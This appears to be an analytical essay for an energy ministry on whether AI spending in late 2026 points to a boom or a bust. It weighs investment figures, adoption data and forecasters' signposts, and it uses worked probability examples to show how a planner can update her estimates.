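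Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Only Microsoft had money left over after its spending. The companies' combined market value fell by about $900 billion after they announced their results in late October. But customers are paying for AI. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, and the company says demand for its data centres exceeds what it can supply.

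Lenders have also become more cautious. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* reports that investors now demand a higher premium on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and that insurance against a default by the data-centre companies Oracle and CoreWeave costs more. But bond and share prices tend to fall together when investors become nervous, so the minister should count them as a single signpost. These prices can also change quickly. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

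### Diffusion

More firms are paying for AI. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were among them. This is strong evidence that businesses are still interested in AI, but $100,000 is less than many of these companies pay a single engineer, and about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from five customers. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay.

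None of these figures shows that AI has made firms more productive. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI helped some workers but that the effect was not yet visible in economy-wide statistics. They also cited research that found only small effects on the labour market. *The economic impact of AI* describes an upturn in US productivity since 2023, some of it in service industries that use technology rather than make it. Growth in American oil and gas production contributed to the upturn, and AI may have too.

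US output grew by 2.1% in the year to September 2026, and the investment bank Jefferies attributes about two thirds of this to AI-driven capital spending, according to NDTV Profit. This kind of growth would also occur before a bust. Investment in software and computing equipment reached 5.35% of GDP, above the previous record of 4.46%, set in December 2000 during the dot-com crash.

The lack of a clear productivity gain is weak evidence for a bust, because organisations take years to change how they work. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a visible gain by now in a boom and a 5% chance in a bust. If the minister initially put the probability of a boom at 50%, seeing no gain would lower it only to 46%, whereas seeing one would have raised it to 80%.

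AI use can also hurt the companies that provide it. Google users who see an AI summary click through to a website on only 8% of visits, and Google's search revenue growth fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. This is evidence for diffusion but against payback.

### O'Reilly's signs

O’Reilly, a publisher of books and courses for programmers, tried to distinguish between two scenarios in an essay written in late 2025. In its "economic singularity", AI does most mental work within the decade. In the other scenario, AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and today's valuations are a bubble. O'Reilly listed signs to watch for, including these:

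| Sign | What O'Reilly said it points to | Has it appeared by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement in AI that surprises insiders | Singularity | Partly. METR's finding surprised many specialists, but it depends on unreleased models. |
| Demand for AI computing that meets or exceeds capacity | Singularity | Yes, if Google is right about its own data centres. |
| Job losses and bankruptcies in many industries | Singularity | Not clearly. The US economy is still growing. |
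| AI companies and their suppliers financing one another | Bubble | Yes. Chipmakers bought shares in Anthropic before it went public. |
| Investors demanding profits that AI companies can't deliver | Bubble | Partly. Anthropic is close to breaking even, while OpenAI loses billions. |
| Business projects that never get past the trial stage | Bubble | Probably not in general, judging by what Anthropic's customers spend. |
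| AI that is useful but still needs human oversight | Normal technology | Yes. People still direct the research even at Anthropic. |

Signs from all three lists have appeared, partly because many of them would occur in either scenario. O'Reilly didn't say how likely each sign was in each scenario, so readers can't tell how much to change their beliefs. For example, if excess demand has a 90% chance of appearing in a boom and 50% in a bust, while impatient investors have a 40% chance in a boom and 80% in a bust, seeing both signs should lower the minister's probability of a boom from 50% to 47%.

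O'Reilly also called Anthropic's likely success in reaching the stock market before OpenAI "a very strong normal technology signal". Anthropic did get there first, and OpenAI has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. But this doesn't seem to be strong evidence about the technology, because a company that expected a singularity would also want $81 billion to pay for it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus.

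The essay's second bet was about what would burst the bubble. O'Reilly thought that the success of Anthropic and Google might persuade investors that OpenAI couldn't pay for all the data centres it had ordered. This has partly come true. Some investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the main loser from Anthropic's share sale, and Nvidia had already cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre from as much as $250 billion to under $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. But Google's parent company suffered one of the worst falls in October instead of benefiting. The bubble, if it is one, hasn't burst either. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day, even though US share indexes fell to seven-month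 lows.

O'Reilly's third bet was that people would increasingly recognise practical limits on AI's adoption, despite technical progress. O'Reilly imagined chips going into storage because too few data centres had the power to run them. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026), an article on a website for investors, describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity. If this is common, it supports the bet, but it doesn't give the energy ministry a reason to expect a bust, because it means customers would use more power if they could get it.

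O'Reilly also advised readers to distrust benchmarks and corporate surveys and to listen to people who use AI at work. Benchmarks can mislead, but a reader who follows this advice is left mostly with anecdotes, which are easy to find for either scenario.

### RAND's triggers

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if, for example, AI agents show that they can complete several-week software projects by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

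Whether AI has met the first depends on the success rate required, which RAND doesn't specify. In early 2026, the best AI succeeded 80% of the time on METR's tasks of about four hours. If that length has doubled every four months since, it is now about 23 hours, or three working days, and would reach two working weeks in mid-2027. AI has probably come closer at a 50% success rate. By Naam's figures, AI is still very far away on real work at OpenAI and Google.

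The date when AI passes a particular task length also depends on how METR measures the time people take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of four months, that error would move the date by about five months either way. A minister can therefore be more confident in the trend than in the claim that AI has passed a particular length.

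The second trigger is harder to judge. It has probably not been met, though reasonable officials could disagree. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would mean it saves about 41% of the time that research would otherwise take (1 − 1/1.7). That is close to half, but saving researchers' time isn't the same as automating their work, and METR found that people were still in control.

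Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such triggers as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single event of this kind changed policy dramatically. Officials can't define every threshold well in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances they can't foresee.

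This is a good reason not to promise a particular law or number of power stations. But officials who promise nothing can easily decide afterwards that the trigger wasn't important. They could commit to a review instead. For instance, when an AI completes a three-week project, each adviser would have a month to state a new probability and explain it in writing.

### Explaining everything away

After share prices fell in October, a Wall Street veteran quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) called the constraints on spending "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". He may be right, since slower building could prevent a glut. But a fall in share prices can be evidence for a boom only if a rise would be evidence against one, so someone who would also have welcomed a rise isn't using share prices as evidence.

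Sceptics can do the same by saying that companies train their models to pass the benchmarks, that Anthropic's revenue is other investors' money, and that METR's report is worthless because Anthropic blacked out the key data. Each objection has some merit and justifies a smaller update, but sceptics go wrong if they shrink every update almost to nothing. If ten independent signposts each favour a scenario by 2 to 1, they should move someone from 50% to 99.9% confidence in it. If she finds a reason to treat each as favouring it by only 1.1 to 1, she ends up at 72%, even though each adjustment may have seemed reasonable.

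A simple protection is to write down the two probabilities for each signpost before anyone knows the result. An adviser can still argue later that the figures were wrong, but she has to explain why she didn't think so at the time. It also helps to ask an adviser who thinks a boom more likely to choose the signposts for a bust, and vice versa.

### Never moving at all

The opposite mistake is never updating, which is easier to confuse with open-mindedness. A minister who says every year that both scenarios remain possible will never be wrong, but she isn't learning anything. An informative signpost should change her estimate whether or not it appears. In the first example, her estimate should go from 50% to 67% if the signpost appears and to 36% if it doesn't. If ten such signposts could have appeared by now and her estimate has never moved from 50%, she has ignored them.

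She may have good reason to return to 50% if the evidence cancels out, as it nearly did with excess demand and impatient investors. Her records will then show her estimate rising and falling in between. If they show the same figure every time, someone should ask her what evidence would change it, because if she can't name any, she is including the second scenario only for appearance.

A minister can also revise her ministry's plan too often. If she changes it after every bad week for AI shares, she will waste money on changes she soon reverses. She can avoid this by updating her probabilities whenever a signpost resolves but changing the plan only when one of them crosses 33% or 65%.

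### When neither scenario fits

Comparing two scenarios shows only which of them predicted events better. Suppose something happens that had a 2% chance under the boom scenario and a 1% chance under the bust scenario. This doubles the odds of a boom relative to a bust, although both scenarios predicted the event badly. To notice this, the minister needs a third possibility, "something else", with some weight from the start. If she gives the boom and the bust 45% each and "something else" 10%, and thinks such an event would have a 20% chance under "something else", the weights become 27%, 13% and 60%. The 20% is a guess, because nobody has described the third scenario yet, but the 60% is a clear reason to write one.

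The evidence of late 2026 fits neither scenario very well. The leading AI company by number of users is struggling to raise $20 billion, which would be surprising in a simple boom, but AI is also speeding up AI research, which would be surprising in a simple bust. O'Reilly thought from the beginning that the most likely outcome was in between, with AI reaching a general level at coding, text and video but remaining a normal technology for physical work and complex reasoning. METR's results show a similar split, with fast gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer and weak results on tasks that need judgment.

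The ministry could turn this into a third scenario, in which AI does a huge amount of checkable work, competition keeps prices low, and many investors lose money. Data centres might then need far more than 2 gigawatts, even though newspapers would probably call it a bust.
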